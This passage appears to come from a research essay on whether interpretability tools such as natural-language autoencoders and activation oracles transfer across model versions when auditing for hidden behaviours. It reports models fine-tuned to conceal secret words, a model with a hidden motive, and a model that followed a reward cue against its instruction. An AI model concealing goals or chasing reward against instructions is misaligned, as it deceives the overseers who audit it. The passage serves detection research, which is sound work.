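All the activations in that analysis came from an early snapshot of the model. When Anthropic had used the same procedure for Claude Opus 5 in July, the activations also came from a snapshot earlier than the released model. This fits the usual practice that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, of training an NLA from an early version of each Claude model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another third-party summary, the explainer for Claude Mythos Preview was also an earlier version of that model.

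Training the NLA on an early snapshot of the model lets this training overlap with the model's own, but later training may add behaviours that the snapshot lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they didn't study it carefully. Earlier work on fine-tuning makes this plausible, since the base model's mechanisms usually survive, but fine-tuning can also add new components, which is a reason for caution.

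Releases are frequent enough for the gap to matter. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic followed it with one for Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and then came the cards for Opus 5 on 24 July and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. That is a new card every four weeks on average. The computing cost of a new explainer fits into such a schedule, at least for models of the sizes in this table:

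| Explainer | Model it reads | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle (Karvonen and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 10 GPU-hours |
| Activation oracle (Karvonen and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | 90 GPU-hours |
| Small shared decoder (*Universal Activation Verbalizer*) | A 12-billion-parameter model | 14.3 GPU-hours per pass through the training data |
| Decoder the same size as the model (*Universal Activation Verbalizer*) | A 12-billion-parameter model | 33.6 GPU-hours per pass through the training data |
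| NLA (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Gemma-3-27B | 576 GPU-hours for the second phase of training |

(The last figure is 1.5 days on 16 GPUs. The GPUs are not all of the same type, so the comparison is rough.)

Each of the 75 circuits for copying repeated text in small Pythia models took about 10 GPU-hours. An oracle that can answer many kinds of question about an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about as much computing time as one circuit for one task in a much smaller model. Circuits that people label by hand also take months of skilled work, which is a stronger reason to reuse labels than computing time is.

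An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which transcripts and tokens to examine, and they will miss behaviour that appears elsewhere.

### When refitting makes a tool worse

Refitting doesn't always help. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five secret words. They compared three oracles on each copy: one trained on the original model, one on a copy with a different secret, and one on a copy with the same secret.

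| Oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Came close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracle fitted to the right secret did worst. A linear probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, but the oracle had learned not to report it. A plausible reason is that the secret was present in all its training activations but was almost never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

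These figures come from copies that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the secret-word game. All the oracles did worse on copies that refused to discuss the secret, and the differences were smaller. The 35% is still a useful warning, because a 35% detection rate in the invented audit, with the same false-alarm rate, would leave a 7% chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean result.

An NLA may be less prone to this problem, because it has to describe whatever helps rebuild the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started an NLA from a model with a hidden motive, its descriptions mentioned the motive more often as training went on. Nobody has compared the two kinds of explainer on the same models, so this explanation is still a guess. A cautious auditor would use one explainer trained on the original model and another trained on the final version, and investigate where they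 disagree.

### Does oversight need circuits to be stable?

Bali and colleagues, who measured how much attention heads vary across seeds, consider stable circuits necessary for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that people can't check directly. In their example, a model is trained on data about a disease. A circuit that appears in one training run but not in the next may be an accident of the run and reveal nothing about the disease.

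That argument is convincing when a circuit is used to draw conclusions about something beyond the model it came from. Reusing labels requires circuits to be stable across models, but auditing a single deployed model does not. If that model contains a circuit that makes it lie, it doesn't matter whether a retrained copy would contain the same one, as long as the auditor can find the circuit and test it in the deployed model.

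The "periodic table" that Olah and colleagues hoped for in 2020 is attractive because it could be reused across models. Judging by the evidence on transfer, its entries should be algorithms with tests for recognising them, not lists of parts. The entry for induction heads already has this form, since anyone can run the repeated-sequence test on a new transformer. Auditors could use even a short table to decide what to look for, but they could not tell which mechanisms were missing from it. Chemists could predict missing elements from the pattern of the known ones, but there is no comparable theory of which mechanisms a language model might use to deceive, so a clean result would mean only that the model has none of the known mechanisms.

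Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), as Bali and colleagues summarise them, argue that current AI systems are too complex to understand by working up from neurons and small circuits, and that researchers should start from patterns of activity across many neurons instead. The findings on transfer lend this some support, since a linear map often recovers shared information between models whose individual heads and neurons don't match. But top-down methods still need refitting for each model because the coordinates differ. They also can't distinguish a model that tracks nested brackets from one that merely counts them, if both represent the answer in the same way. That distinction matters when an auditor wants to predict what a model will do on unusual inputs.

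On a more pragmatic view, the dispute matters less than whether a tool helps people find real problems in the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA this way by giving an AI auditor different sets of tools and asking it to find out why the model with the hidden motive behaved as it did. Auditors with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data, while SAEs did not reliably help in any set-up. But searching the pretraining data alone worked well, and adding an NLA to that search did not help.

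This seems the right standard for choosing tools, since it accepts a labelled circuit if the circuit helps on the target. But researchers can only score a tool on secrets they planted. If the planted behaviours all come from similar training, a high score may not carry over to models trained differently, just as a circuit predictor's score on compiled programs may not. The choice of test models therefore matters as much as the choice of tool.

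### Checks on the target

Researchers should test a transferred label by intervening on the new model before anyone acts on it. If a head is labelled as passing on a particular signal, replacing that signal should change the output in a predictable way. As with transferred circuits, a random replacement and labels for an unrelated task should have less effect. Where backup components are likely, researchers also need to disable several components at once.

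The same kind of check works for explanations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to give an odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and rebuilt the activation from the original and edited versions. Adding the difference to the model's activations made odd answers more common, and a random vector had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than just making certain words more likely. In a similar test on a planned rhyme, the intervention worked only about half the time.

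For some internal states, such as whether a model represents its situation as a test, there is no known correct answer to check a measure against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked their NLA-based measure of that state by changing things that should raise or lower it. When they made test prompts more realistic, for example, the measure generally fell or stayed the same. They caution that the measure is useful for comparing conditions but isn't a probability. A developer would have to recalibrate an alarm threshold based on it before using that threshold on another model.

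Measuring reconstruction error also takes little compute and can reveal that a tool doesn't fit a new model. If an explainer or an SAE reconstructs activations, its error on the new model should be close to its error on the old one. The SAE that McCann copied between Pythia seeds would have failed this check badly. Passing the check doesn't show that the individual features transfer, because a rotation repaired that SAE's reconstruction far better than it repaired its features.

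All these checks guard mainly against attributing a behaviour to the wrong component. They can't reveal a behaviour that the tool never flagged. To estimate how often the tool misses a behaviour, researchers need models in which they already know what it should find.

### Test models made in different ways

Models can learn the same hidden behaviour from examples of it, from documents that describe it, or from rewards that happen to favour it. These routes may produce different mechanisms, so a tool that detects the behaviour in one model could miss it in another.

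Early evidence suggests that how a model is trained affects detection. The copies of Qwen that gave hints about their secret word were easier to read than those trained to refuse. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also leave traces in the activations that make a test too easy, so Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned their secret-word models on data that was 90% ordinary conversation.

Suppose researchers plant one behaviour by four routes and a tool detects it at rates of 95%, 90%, 60% and 20%. At the average rate of about 66%, a clean result in the invented audit would leave a 3.8% chance of a hidden behaviour. If the real behaviour arose by the route that is hardest to detect, the chance would be 8.6%, only slightly below the 10% before the audit. Developers should therefore publish the detection rate for each route. The average is meaningful only if they know how often each route occurs in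 practice, which they don't know for accidental behaviours.

### Splitting tests by mechanism

Tests of supervised methods usually keep the training and test tasks apart. Graph Circuit Learning's test did this carefully, but the same procedure produced all its networks. To find out whether labels survive a change of mechanism, researchers would have to keep the mechanisms apart instead. Modular addition shows the difference:

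| Split | Training networks | Test networks | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| By task | Clocks and pizzas with modulus 59 | Clocks and pizzas with modulus 61 | The predictor works for a new modulus |
| By mechanism | Clocks with both moduli | Pizzas with both moduli | The predictor works for a different computation |

A predictor could score perfectly on the split by task by learning to recognise the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Nobody has yet tested a supervised circuit method on the split by mechanism.

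An ordinary benchmark can hide the problem even if it includes several mechanisms. Suppose that 90% of the test networks use the labelled mechanism, which the tool detects 95% of the time, and the rest use others, which it detects 5% of the time. The overall detection rate is 86%. If only 30% of the behaviours in real models use the labelled mechanism, the same tool detects 32% of them, as in the invented audit. Reporting the 95% and 5% rates separately, instead of only the combined 86%, would have warned the developer.

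Researchers can make such splits easily for small networks, where they can write down the candidate algorithms. With language models, they first have to sort the networks by mechanism. They could group them by their answers on inputs where the candidates disagree, as Li and colleagues did with brackets, or use Sun and Toneva's score for whether two models share an explanation. If neither is possible, they can split the networks by training route instead, though different routes sometimes lead to the same mechanism.

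Each group should then serve once as the test set, with the predictor trained on the others. The comparison should include a method fitted directly to the test networks, such as EAP. If EAP also does badly on a group, those circuits are hard to find by any method. If only the predictor does badly, the labels have failed to transfer.
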